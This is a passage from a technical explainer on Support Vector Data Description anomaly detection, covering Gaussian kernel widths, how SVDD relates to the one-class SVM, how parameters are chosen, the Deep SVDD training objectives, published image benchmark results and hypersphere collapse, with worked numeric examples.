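Only the middle term depends on z, so the detector accepts z when its weighted similarity to the support vectors, Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ), reaches a fixed cut-off. Each support vector contributes a bump with a height equal to its weight, and the boundary lies where the sum of the bumps falls to the cut-off. This boundary can bend and can break into separate pieces.

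The sensor readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, where a loose cable caused the 10, show the difference. With a plain sphere, no value of C excludes the 10 without also excluding the good reading 0. With a Gaussian kernel of width s = 2 and C = 0.35, the solution is:

| Reading | Weight | Weighted similarity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 | 0.359 | On the boundary |
| 1 | 0 | 0.373 | Inside |
| 2 | 0 | 0.373 | Inside |
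| 3 | 0.325 | 0.359 | On the boundary |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.350 | Outside |
| 7 (new) | – | 0.043 | Outside |

The detector now accepts everything from 0 to 3 and rejects both 7 and 10. If the cable had produced 100 instead of 10, the accepted range would be the same, because the similarity between the bad reading and the good ones is practically zero in either case.

The protection works only in a narrow range of C, from about 0.333 to 0.356. Above that range the detector accepts the 10 as an isolated point, and below it the detector rejects 0 and 3 as well. The kernel also does not help against many identical bad readings when ν equals their share of the data, because they can carry enough weight to create their own accepted region.

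### Very small and very large widths

The width s sets the distance over which similarity fades, and its two extremes follow from the dual. Since K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1 and the weights sum to 1, the dual becomes:

maximise 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

When s is much smaller than the gaps between training points, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is almost zero for every pair of different points. What remains is 1 − Σ αᵢ², which is largest when all the weights equal 1/N. Every training point is then a support vector, and the weighted similarity becomes:

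(1/N) Σ exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/s²)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the Parzen density estimate, which puts an equal bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The detector accepts little beyond near-copies of its training data. With s = 0.3, the five readings each have a weight of 0.2 and the cut-off is also about 0.2. A new reading of 1.5 has a weighted similarity of only 0.025, so the detector rejects it even though it lies between two good readings.

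When s is much larger than the whole data set, exp(−u/s²) is close to 1 − u/s². Substituting this into the dual gives:

1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ(1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/s²) = (2/s²)(Σ αᵢ‖xᵢ‖² − ‖Σ αᵢxᵢ‖²)

The last bracket is the dual objective of the plain sphere. The factor 2/s² does not affect which weights are best, so the weights are the same as without a kernel. The same approximation turns the squared distance in the feature space into 2/s² times the ordinary squared distance to the centre. A very large width therefore gives the plain sphere again. With s = 100 and C = 0.4, the five readings again give an accepted interval from 1 to about 7.4.

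Tax and Duin plotted the boundary for values of s between these extremes, using a banana-shaped data set in two dimensions. At s = 2, the boundary followed small details of the data. At s = 12, roughly the size of the whole set, it was close to a circle.

### When SVDD and the one-class SVM coincide

The one-class SVM looks for a hyperplane that separates the mapped data from the origin, with as large a margin as possible. Its dual is:

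minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νN)

With C = 1/(νN), this differs from the Gaussian SVDD dual only by a constant, a sign and a factor of one half, none of which changes the optimal weights. The two methods agree because all mapped points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a plane can cut exactly the same cap from its surface as the SVDD sphere does.

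Ruff and colleagues state the condition more generally: the two methods are equivalent for any kernel in which K(x, x) is the same positive number for every x. Otherwise, the SVDD dual contains an extra term, Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ), which gives more weight to points far from the origin and which the one-class SVM lacks. For example, given the readings 1, 2, 3 and 10, with ordinary inner products and no slack, SVDD accepts the interval from 1 to 10. The one-class SVM separates the same data from zero with a threshold at 1 and accepts everything above it, including a reading of 1,000. Users who want the two to agree without a Gaussian kernel can first rescale every input vector to length 1, although this discards any information in the lengths.

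Because of this equivalence, results about the one-class SVM also apply to SVDD. Ruff and colleagues cite a proof that, as the amount of data grows, the accepted region converges to the smallest region containing a fraction 1 − ν of the target class. Because this guarantee assumes unlimited data, it is little help to an engineer who must choose a kernel width with 400 readings.

### Choosing the width

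Choosing s is hard because the training set contains no anomalies, so trying several widths on held-out data reveals only their false alarms.

The share of training points that are support vectors estimates the share of normal inputs the detector will reject. Strictly, it is an upper bound on the leave-one-out rejection rate, because a support vector may still fall inside the boundary after the detector is refitted without it.

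Smaller widths generally produce more support vectors, so this bound can be used to set s. A user who will tolerate a 5% false alarm rate can adjust the width until about 5% of the training points are support vectors. This requires ν to be 0.05 or less, since at least a fraction ν of the points must be support vectors. Tax and Duin checked the estimate on handwritten threes, which they compressed from 1,024 pixels to about 30 features. Of 400 training images, 11% became support vectors, and the detector rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12%. One of the rejected images was a thirteen that had not been split into separate digits.

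The support vector count does not settle the matter, because many combinations of s and ν give the same share. It also contains no information about how many anomalies the detector will accept. Tax and Duin's remedy was to invent some anomalies. They scattered artificial outliers uniformly in and around the target class and chose s and ν to minimise:

λ × (support vectors / N) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial outliers accepted)

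The second share estimates the volume inside the boundary, so the rule favors a small region that still accepts most of the target class. Varying the weight λ, usually set to ½, between 0.1 and 0.9 made little difference in almost all of the tests.

Where the artificial outliers come from matters much more. A box is the easiest shape to fill evenly, but in many dimensions nearly all of its volume is in the corners. The largest ball that fits inside a 12-dimensional cube takes up only 0.03% of the cube. Tax and Duin therefore drew their outliers from the smallest sphere around the training data. To draw a point evenly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a program takes a random direction from a Gaussian distribution and gives the point a length of u^(1/d), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. (The paper prints the exponent as 2/d, which would crowd the points towards the centre.)

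They tested the rule on patches from an image with two textures, one of which was the target class. They trained the detector on 400 patches and used 100,000 artificial outliers for the rule.

| Features kept | Shape filled with outliers | Chosen s | Target patches rejected | Other texture accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Sphere | 6.06 | 4.9% | 41.9% |
| 35 | Sphere | 4.67 | 3.0% | 40.0% |
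| 12 | Sphere | 2.87 | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| 12 | Box | 4.49 | 1.6% | 50.7% |

With 160 features, almost none of the artificial outliers landed inside the boundary at any width, so the rule did not tighten it. This happened because lengthening the edges of a 160-dimensional cube by 10% multiplies its volume by about four million. Cutting the data to 12 features made the rule useful, but only with outliers drawn from a sphere.

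Real anomalies are seldom spread evenly, so the rule can choose a poor setting even when it has enough outliers. With 35 features, its choice gave an average error of 21.5% over the two textures, compared with 8.5% for the best of twelve manual settings. Finding that manual setting required real examples of the other texture. On another image, the detector accepted 98.9% of the wrong texture, which consisted of shorter versions of the same straws and lay inside the target class. A mixture of Gaussians did no better, so the problem was the features, not the width.

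On the first image, with 12 features, the mixture's boundary was much looser than SVDD's. With 24 Gaussians, the mixture rejected 0.5% of the target patches and accepted 29.4% of the other texture, while SVDD rejected 6.5% and accepted 15.6%. Because the two detectors balanced these errors differently, the figures do not show which one ranks inputs better.

*The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to choose the kernel width s without creating artificial outliers or solving the SVDD problem. It first groups the training data into a few clusters, usually five, and takes their centres as landmarks. For a given width, it then measures how well combinations of the mapped landmarks reproduce each mapped training point. The average quality of this fit, g(s), lies between 0 and 1. It is low when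 s is small, because most points then resemble no landmark, and approaches 1 when s is large, because all points then look alike. The chosen width is the one at which g(s) rises fastest.

For example, with a single landmark at distance D from the training points, g(s) = exp(−2D²/s²). Its slope is greatest at s = 2D/√3, or about 1.15D, so the rule picks a width close to the typical distance between the data and the landmark, where kernel values distinguish near points from far ones. The published version of the kernel divides by 2s² instead of s², so a user has to multiply its suggested width by √2 before using it in the formula above.

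The trace criterion's main advantage is speed. With N points and r landmarks, each evaluation takes about Nr² steps, whereas several competing rules compare every pair of points and take about N². Chaudhuri and colleagues applied it to data sets with two million observations. They justify choosing the steepest point empirically and accept that the rule may fail on some kinds of data. The criterion also does not depend on ν or on the false alarm rate the user can tolerate, so it is still worth checking the share of support vectors afterwards.

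All these rules choose one width for all features. If one sensor reports pressure in pascals and another reports temperature in degrees, the pressure readings can dominate the distances because their numbers are larger. Users normally put the features on a common scale first, and how they do this can affect the boundary as much as s does.

### Features and operating conditions

The training data also have to cover the machine's normal operating conditions. Suppose an engineer describes each pump reading by its vibration strength at different frequencies and trains the detector on readings from a single speed.

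A rotating machine vibrates mainly at its running frequency and its multiples. A shaft turning 50 times a second produces peaks at 50, 100 and 150 Hz, and at 46 turns a second those peaks move to 46, 92 and 138 Hz. This shifts the energy into different features, so a healthy reading at a new speed can be farther from the training data than a faulty reading at the old speed.

In that case, widening the kernel would not fix the detector, because a boundary loose enough to include the unseen speeds would also include faults at the familiar speed. An engineer can solve the problem by recording the pump at more speeds, or by measuring frequency as a multiple of the running speed so that the peaks stay in place.

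### The cost of kernels

Kernel SVDD compares every training point with every other, so its kernel matrix has N² entries for N points. For 1,000 pump readings, that is one million numbers, which any laptop can hold. The tests by Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples per language model, for which the matrix would have about 42 billion entries and take up 340 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Solvers can save memory by computing entries as they need them instead of storing the whole matrix, but they then have to compute some entries more than once.

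The trained kernel detector also takes a lot of computation to run. A plain sphere needs only its centre and radius, but a kernel detector has to keep its support vectors and compare each new input with all of them. At least νN of the N training points are support vectors, so with ν = 0.05 and 206,000 examples, every test involves at least 10,300 comparisons, and this minimum grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

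Some users can do without a kernel. In *Dual Coordinate-Descent Methods for Linear One-Class SVM and SVDD*, Chou, Lin and Lin argue that the linear versions may suit some high-dimensional data better, and they develop faster training methods for them. Linear SVDD fits a plain sphere, so it works only if the features already gather the target class into a compact group. Kernel methods remain difficult to use. Hussein and Anwar, reviewing the field in December 2025, still listed sensitivity to parameters and complex optimisation among its open problems, and Ruff and colleagues add that choosing a suitable kernel can become impractical for complex data.

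## Deep SVDD and its two training objectives

Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network, so the user no longer chooses a measure of similarity by hand. In SVDD, the kernel fixes where every training point lies in the feature space, and training finds the best centre and radius. In Deep SVDD, the user fixes the centre, and training changes the network's weights to move the points towards it. If training could also move the centre, it could easily reach a perfect but useless solution that maps every input to the same point.

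Deep SVDD fits the network and the sphere together. The detectors that Ruff and colleagues call "mixed" instead fit a one-class SVM to the features of a network already trained for another task.

The network also avoids the main computational drawbacks of kernels. Training needs no N × N matrix, and the computation per pass over the data grows in proportion to N. Scoring a new input requires no stored training data, only one pass through the network and a measurement of the distance from its output to the centre, which was a list of 32 or 128 numbers in the 2018 experiments. However, the problem is no longer convex, so training may find only a local optimum, and different random starting points give different detectors.

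### The two objectives

Let φ(x; W) be the network's output for an input x. It is a vector, and W stands for all the network's weights. The soft-boundary objective is:

minimise over R and W: R² + (1/(νN)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − a‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

As before, a is the centre, R is the radius, N is the number of training points and ν is the slack setting, between 0 and 1. The first two terms are those of kernel SVDD, except that the network's output replaces the mapped point and each slack is written as the smallest value its constraint allows. The third term, called weight decay, discourages large weights. Wˡ is the set of weights in layer l, ‖Wˡ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets the term's strength (10⁻⁶ in the 2018 image experiments).

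The mean-distance objective is simpler:

minimise over W: (1/N) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − a‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

One-Class Deep SVDD has no radius and no ν. Its official name doesn't distinguish it from the soft-boundary version, which is also a one-class method. In the code that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues published, the option that selects it is confusingly called "hard_margin", although it is unrelated to the hard sphere that must contain every point.

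The mean-distance objective is a special case of the soft-boundary one. With ν = 1 and R = 0, the first term disappears and the second becomes (1/N) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − a‖²). Squared distances are never negative, so the maximum has no effect and this is the mean squared distance. R = 0 is also an optimal radius when ν = 1, because νN = N allows every point to lie outside.

Both versions use the squared distance ‖φ(x; W) − a‖² as the anomaly score. With the soft boundary, the user can subtract R² so that inputs outside the sphere have positive scores. This lowers every score equally, so it does not change the AUROC.

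The training set contains no anomalies, so neither objective has a term that pushes them away, and the method has to separate them indirectly. For the network to map many handwritten threes to almost the same point, its output has to depend on the features they share and very little on those that vary, such as slant and thickness. An input that lacks the shared features should then map to a different point.

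Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, tracked this effect while training a network with the mean-distance loss on one class of photographs. Both the normal images and the anomalies moved towards the centre. The normal images moved faster at first, so the anomalies became relatively more distant and easier to detect. With longer training, this relative gap closed.

### Training step by step

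The procedure in the 2018 image experiments had four stages.

1. **Pretrain an autoencoder.** An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an input into a short vector and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from it. Ruff and colleagues gave the encoder the same layers as the Deep SVDD network and trained the pair for 350 epochs (passes over the training data) to minimise the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. They then discarded the decoder and used the encoder's weights as the starting point.
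2. **Set the centre.** They ran training images through this starting network once and averaged the outputs. The average became the centre a and stayed fixed from then on. Other centres gave similar results, but one near the network's initial outputs made training faster and more reliable.
3. **Update the network.** For each batch of 200 images, the program computed the loss and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce it. This went on for 250 epochs, the last 100 with smaller adjustments.
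4. **Update the radius.** This stage applies only to the soft boundary. After every five epochs, the program held the network fixed and solved for the best R.

Training updates the radius R in a separate stage from the network weights because the two usually have very different scales, so a step size that suits one may be far too large or too small for the other.

### The radius update picks a quantile

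With the network fixed, finding R is the same problem already solved for kernel SVDD with a fixed centre. The best R² is the 1 − ν quantile of the squared distances, which is the level at which the number of points outside the sphere crosses νN.

Suppose ten training points have squared distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20, and ν is 0.25, so νN = 2.5. The objective, leaving out weight decay, is:

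- for R² = 7: 7 + (1 + 2 + 13)/2.5 = 13.4
- for R² = 8: 8 + (1 + 12)/2.5 = 13.2
- for R² = 9: 9 + 11/2.5 = 13.4

The best value is 8, the third-largest squared distance, which leaves two points outside. In general, a program can find the best value by sorting the squared distances from largest to smallest and taking the one at position νN, rounded up.

The radius stays at this value for the next five epochs while the network pulls the outside points inwards. If their squared distances fall from 9 and 20 to 7 and 12 and the others stay the same, the third-largest distance is now 7, so the next update reduces R² from 8 to 7. The point at 8, which was on the boundary, is now outside, and the network starts to pull it in as well. The sphere therefore shrinks in steps, with about a fraction ν of the points outside after each update.

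Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, argue that Deep SVDD predicts less accurately because it estimates its centre and radius heuristically, using an average for the centre and a quantile for the radius. The criticism of the centre is reasonable, although the similar results with other centres suggest the choice matters little. The criticism of the radius is weaker, because the quantile exactly minimises the soft-boundary objective for a given network. An inaccurate final radius also cannot lower the AUROC, though an inaccurate radius during training can affect what the network learns. Yang and colleagues instead learn the centre and radius as weights of the network's last layer. Their method also trains on a few labelled anomalies, which Deep SVDD does not use.

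### Which points move the network

The gradient of the loss with respect to a point's output gives the direction and strength with which that point influences the weights. For the output zᵢ = φ(xᵢ; W), the two objectives give:

- soft-boundary: (2/(νN))(zᵢ − a) if the point is outside the sphere, and 0 if it is inside
- mean-distance: (2/N)(zᵢ − a) for every point

Training moves against the gradient, so a point with a non-zero gradient pulls the network towards mapping it closer to the centre. These are the sizes of the pull for four of the ten points in the example, with R² = 8:

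| Squared distance | Soft-boundary pull | Mean-distance pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 3.58 | 0.89 |

Under the soft boundary, a point outside the sphere pulls 1/ν times as hard as it would under the mean-distance objective, and a point inside has no pull at all. Points inside still move, because all inputs share the same weights, but they have no say in where they go. (Weight decay also changes the weights slightly under both objectives.)

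When ν is small, each update depends on very few examples, because only images outside the sphere contribute. In a batch of 200, that is about two images if ν is 0.01 and about twenty if ν is 0.1. The mean-distance objective uses all 200, so its updates should be less erratic.

### When to use each objective

Ruff and colleagues proposed the mean-distance objective for training data that are mostly normal, and presented the soft boundary as a way to include a prior estimate of the share of anomalies. Recent papers choose their objectives accordingly. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) uses the mean-distance objective and explains that pulling every sample toward the center fits the assumption that all the training data belong to one class. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026), which deals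 with contaminated training data, uses the soft boundary.

The gradients and the contamination tests by Kim and colleagues both suggest almost the opposite advice, because the soft-boundary objective has its largest gradients on the examples most likely to be anomalies.

The soft boundary makes more sense when the examples far from the centre are rare but normal. In the pump example, with 1,000 readings at low speed and 20 at full speed, the full-speed readings have 2% of the total weight under the mean-distance objective, so they have little effect on training. With a soft boundary and ν = 0.05, νN is 51. If the 20 full-speed readings are the farthest from the centre, they have 20/51 of the weight, or 39%, and training pulls them strongly inward. It would do the same for 20 readings from a loose cable, so the soft boundary is sensible only when someone has checked the data. Otherwise the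 mean-distance objective is the better default. It has one fewer setting, and a user who wants a boundary can still take a quantile of the distances after training.

### The 2018 image experiments

Ruff and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each with ten classes. In each experiment, they treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. They trained on images from the normal class only, about 6,000 for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and tested on 10,000 images from all ten classes. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10.

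Averaging their published results over the ten classes gives these AUROCs:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, mean-distance | 0.948 | 0.648 |
| Deep SVDD, soft-boundary | 0.935 | 0.633 |
| Isolation forest | 0.923 | 0.555 |
| Kernel SVDD | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| AnoGAN | 0.913 | 0.618 |
| Autoencoder | 0.897 | 0.594 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.869 | 0.649 |

An isolation forest scores an input by how quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest. AnoGAN trains a network to generate normal images and scores an input by how closely the network can reproduce it. The autoencoder scores an input by the error in reconstructing it.

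Deep SVDD was clearly ahead on the digits. The largest gain over kernel SVDD was for the digit 5, where the AUROC rose from 0.771 to 0.885 with the mean-distance objective. The comparison slightly favoured kernel SVDD, because Ruff and colleagues chose its kernel width using a random tenth of the labelled test images, which a real user would not have, and reported the better of its results for two values of ν, 0.01 and 0.1.

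On the photographs, Deep SVDD performed only about as well as kernel SVDD. The kernel density estimate did just as well with a width chosen from the normal training images alone, so kernel SVDD's help from labelled test images doesn't explain the result. The kernel methods beat both forms of Deep SVDD on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues observed that these pictures have a simple overall structure: most truck pictures divide into street and sky, and deer and frog pictures tend to have similar colours throughout. A method that compares whole images can use such regularities. On birds, neither form of Deep SVDD did noticeably better than chance.

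The mean-distance objective matched or beat the soft boundary on all ten digits and on nine of the ten photograph classes. The published soft-boundary figures are also the better of the results from the same two values of ν, so less tuning does not explain the soft boundary's lower scores.

Photographs are harder than digits because the anomalies differ from the normal class more in what they depict than in colour or texture. In their later review, Ruff and colleagues call these semantic anomalies and note that a dog can resemble some cats more, pixel by pixel, than the cats resemble one another. Training on cats alone does little to make a network learn the difference between cats and dogs. All cats have fur and four legs, so a network can map them near the centre by responding to those features, but it will then map dogs there too. Reiss and colleagues report this failure on a larger set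 of cat and dog photographs, where Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.505.

### How much the features contribute

Reiss and colleagues tested how much of Deep SVDD's performance comes from pulling the points towards the centre. They kept the pretrained autoencoder and the scoring from the original code but replaced the 250 epochs of sphere training with whitening, a fixed linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Whitening needs no training, yet it performed about as well on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.646 against 0.648 for Deep SVDD.

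Reiss and colleagues then switched to features from a network trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such a network learns features that are useful for many other images. They scored each CIFAR-10 test image by the average distance from its features to those of the nearest training images. Without further training, this reached 0.925. Training the network further with the mean-distance loss raised the figure to 0.962. Scoring by distance to the centre, as Deep SVDD does, instead of to the nearest neighbours gave 0.942.

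A loss and score similar to those that gave 0.648 in 2018 therefore gave 0.942 with a better starting network. ImageNet pretraining can't account for the whole gain, because the network was also much larger and Reiss and colleagues had to limit the training to keep the features from degrading. But most of the gain was present before any one-class training began.

The CIFAR-10 test is no longer purely one-class, because ImageNet contains labelled dogs, frogs and trucks, and the network had already learned to distinguish many of the classes that serve as anomalies. Reiss and colleagues address this problem by testing on images that look nothing like ImageNet. On aerial photographs, the untrained nearest-neighbour method scored 0.930 and Deep SVDD 0.700. On microscope pictures of white blood cells, with about 59 training images per class, they scored 0.874 and 0.712. These results do not resolve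 the problem for CIFAR-10, but they show that the features help even where ImageNet's labels could not have taught the network to distinguish the classes being tested.

### Results on the same test in 2026

*Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo, 2026) collects one-class CIFAR-10 results from many papers. The table below combines some of them with the results of Reiss and colleagues.

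| Method | Additional training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 0.648 |
| Nearest neighbours on ImageNet features | ImageNet | 0.925 |
| PANDA | ImageNet | 0.962 |
| Mean-Shifted Contrastive learning | Pretraining images | 0.972 |
| DLM-SVDD | ImageNet and labelled anomalies | 0.977 to 0.984 |
| PANDA with outlier exposure | ImageNet and unrelated images as stand-in anomalies | 0.989 |

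Mean-Shifted Contrastive learning starts from a pretrained network and trains it to keep different images apart and altered copies of the same image together. It scored 0.972, the best result in the collection for a method trained without anomalies. Two later members of the SVDD family, DMSVDD-DRL and OCMST, reached only 0.712 and 0.748. Yang and colleagues' method reached 0.834 using labelled anomalies.

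The paper's own method, DLM-SVDD, alternates between fitting a kernel SVDD boundary and updating the network. It trains on labelled images from the anomalous classes, at least one for every ten normal images, so its results are not comparable with those of Deep SVDD or PANDA. They do offer some evidence on whether training the features and the boundary together helps. With one anomaly per ten normal images, the AUROC was 0.867 with a frozen ImageNet network and 0.977 with joint training. However, an older method with fixed features reached 0.958 with the same proportion of anomalies, so better frozen features might have produced much of the gain.

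Joint training can also do harm when examples are scarce. Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo ran a second test on ImageNet classes of very unequal size. Joint training raised the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and anomalous images, or on each class) from 91.3% to 92.2% in the classes with the most training images, but lowered it from 78.6% to 72.2% in those with the fewest. Reiss and colleagues likewise found that a set of industrial images, with about 242 training images per class, was too small for much adaptation with the mean-distance loss.

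Frozen features have continued to improve. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses DINOv2, an image network that Meta trained without class labels, and scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the mean after whitening. The average AUROC over nine pairs of data sets was 0.975. This is a different test, because all ten CIFAR-10 classes count as normal and the anomalies come from another collection. The results were uneven, at 0.952 against the photographs of CIFAR-100 but only 0.829 against pictures of house numbers. The scoring is essentially the same whitening that matched Deep SVDD on the autoencoder's features, applied here to much better features.

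There is therefore little reason to train Deep SVDD from scratch on ordinary photographs. Its mean-distance loss is still useful for adapting a pretrained network when there are enough normal images, and researchers still apply Deep SVDD to other kinds of data. *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) combines it with an encoder for changing graphs of network traffic. Reiss and colleagues wrote that the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a strong pretrained network, and a network trained on photographs is not obviously useful for traffic graphs or radar echoes.

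## Hypersphere collapse and how it is prevented

Deep SVDD trains a network to map the target class close to a fixed centre. A constant function that maps every input to the centre does this perfectly, but it detects nothing because every input has an anomaly score of zero. Ruff and colleagues named this failure hypersphere collapse, since the radius shrinks to zero.

A network can have a radius of zero and still be a good detector. Suppose two pumps share a fixed load, so that in healthy running their flows always add up to 4 litres per second. The training readings are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the centre is 4. A network that adds the two flows outputs 4 for every training reading, so its loss and radius are both zero. For a leak with the reading (2, 1) it outputs 3, which gives a score of 1. It can detect the leak because its output is constant only on the training data. A second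 network that ignores its input and always outputs 4 also has zero loss and zero radius, but it gives the leak a score of zero and so misses it.

Both networks give the same distances in the training loss, but the useless constant network has the lower weight-decay penalty. The network that adds the flows has two weights of 1, so its penalty is (λ/2)(1 + 1) = λ. The constant network needs only a bias of 4, and the weight-decay term does not count biases, so its penalty is zero.

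### How a network can become constant

Ruff and colleagues proved that three design choices make collapse possible, one of which is a centre that training can move. If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output, a₀, for every input. If the centre then moves to a₀, every distance is zero, and so is the weight decay. Neither objective can be negative, so no solution is better. Training can also move towards this solution easily. In a network without biases, halving both the centre and the last layer's weights halves every distance and quarters the mean squared distance, but doesn't change how inputs rank by distance from the centre. Deep SVDD therefore fixes the centre. The fixed centre must also differ from a₀, which is the origin for a ReLU network without biases.

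Bias terms allow collapse even when the centre is fixed. A layer with a bias computes σ(Wz + b), where z is the layer's input, W the weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. If W is zero, the layer outputs σ(b) for every input, so the network's final output is also constant. Training can adjust b and the later layers until that output equals the centre, provided the network can produce that value. Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all bias terms from their networks.

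A unit with a bounded activation function can act as a bias. For example, suppose the function is tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, and one feature is at least 0.5 in every training input. A unit that multiplies this feature by 10 and ignores all the others outputs at least tanh(5), or about 0.9999, for every training input, and the next layer can use that near-constant value as a bias. Ruff and colleagues recommend unbounded functions, or functions such as ReLU whose only bound is zero.

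The results for a free centre and for biases show that the network can map every input to the same point. The result for bounded activation functions is weaker because it covers only a finite set of inputs on which the feature keeps its sign. If a fault drives the feature to 0, the tanh unit outputs 0 instead of 0.9999, so the fault may still be detectable. A sigmoid unit is riskier than a tanh unit because with zero weights it outputs exactly 0.5 for every input.

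### What the design rules leave open

In a network of ReLU layers without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. If such a network maps x to a non-zero centre a, it must map 2x to 2a, so it cannot map every input to a. But this protection against collapse depends on inputs that differ in size. For example, if an engineer rescales every vibration spectrum so that its energies sum to 1, a unit that adds up the features outputs 1 for every input, healthy or faulty, and so acts as a bias.

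Partial collapse is harder to rule out. The network's output still varies, but it no longer depends on the features that would reveal an anomaly. Suppose the engineer gives the network a third input, a bearing temperature that ranges from 55 to 65 °C in healthy running. The network that adds the two flows keeps its loss of zero if it ignores the temperature, and giving the temperature any weight in the sum would raise the loss. The network then detects leaks but gives a score of zero to a pump overheating at 90 °C with normal flows. Something similar may explain why, in the experiment by Reiss and colleagues, longer training closed the gap between anomalies and normal photographs.

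A pretrained network may have discarded useful features before one-class training begins. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) removed the pooling layer, which summarises neighbouring values, from a network pretrained on photographs. The one-class SVM and the isolation forest generally detected altered images better with the unpooled features. With these features, Deep SVDD improved on one image dataset but got worse on another.

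A user cannot judge a detector by its training loss, because a low loss does not guarantee that the scores rank inputs in the right order. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke et al., 2025) gives a counterexample in which the data follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, with d above 2, and the centre is the origin. The map sends each input x to a point at distance 1/(α‖x‖) from the centre, so the least likely inputs land nearest to it. The mean squared distance is 1/(α²(d − 2)), which is only 0.00125 for d = 10 and α = 10. A ReLU network without biases could not reproduce this map, because its outputs grow with its inputs, and the proof does not show that training would find it.

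A better check for total collapse is to compare the scores of plainly wrong inputs, such as random noise, with those of held-out normal inputs. A partially collapsed network can pass this check, because its output may still change in response to noise even if it doesn't depend on the temperature.

### Penalties against identical features

Removing biases may leave the network with poorer features, so Chong and colleagues tested two penalties meant to prevent collapse while allowing biases. The variance penalty applies when the outputs for a batch of training images vary less than a set threshold. The random-label penalty adds a temporary layer that has to predict random yes-or-no labels, redrawn at every step. A classifier can only separate examples whose outputs differ, so constantly changing the labels should keep the outputs apart in many directions.

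They started from the pretrained network and used two kinds of test. One was the usual one-class test on CIFAR-10. In the other, all the original images were normal, and the anomalies were copies with random coloured strokes drawn on them. These are the AUROCs with the mean-distance objective:

| Version of Deep SVDD | CIFAR-10, one class normal | CIFAR-10, strokes | VOC2012 photographs, strokes | WikiArt paintings, strokes |
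|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 0.679 | 0.857 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
| Biases, no penalty | 0.677 | 0.851 | 0.765 | 0.834 |
| Biases, random labels | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.788 | 0.842 |
| Biases, variance penalty | 0.676 | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.785 |

Random labels gave the more consistent results, but most of the gains were small. Even the gain of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 strokes is less than the standard deviation of 0.071 for the version without biases. Adding biases with no penalty did little harm. One reason may be that Chong and colleagues trained slowly, for at most 30 epochs, and kept the model from the epoch that did best on a validation set. In the stroke tests, that set contained anomalies, which most users would not have.

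Neither penalty prevents collapse reliably. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, both penalised versions collapsed to a single point, as did the standard version without biases. The formulas suggest that collapse still occurs because the random labels add noise to training without giving a collapsed network a higher loss than any other. The lowest possible average loss on random labels is ln 2, or about 0.69 per label, which any network, collapsed or not, can reach by giving every label a probability of one half.

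In principle, the variance penalty raises the loss when the hypersphere collapses. But Chong and colleagues repeatedly rescaled the penalty to about half the Deep SVDD loss, so it shrinks as that loss approaches zero. They also divided the threshold by ten every three epochs. In preliminary tests, a fixed threshold prevented collapse but could severely hinder feature learning.

Other methods give the network an extra task that a constant output would fail. DASVDD keeps a decoder that must reconstruct each input from its features. DROCC creates artificial anomalies close to the normal data and trains the network to distinguish the two. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DROCC had a higher AUROC than Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10 (0.738 against 0.648) but a lower one on images of clothing (0.843 against 0.903).

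### Flows that cannot collapse

Abu Zaid and colleagues replace the network with a normalising flow, an invertible network that transforms the data into a simple distribution such as a bell curve. The probability density of any input is then the simple distribution's density at the output multiplied by D, the factor by which the network scales volume around the input (the absolute value of the determinant of the network's matrix of derivatives). In a uniformly scaling flow, D is the same for every input.

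If the bell curve has its centre at a and a variance of ½ in every direction, the negative logarithm of the density at x is, apart from a constant:

‖φ(x) − a‖² − ln D

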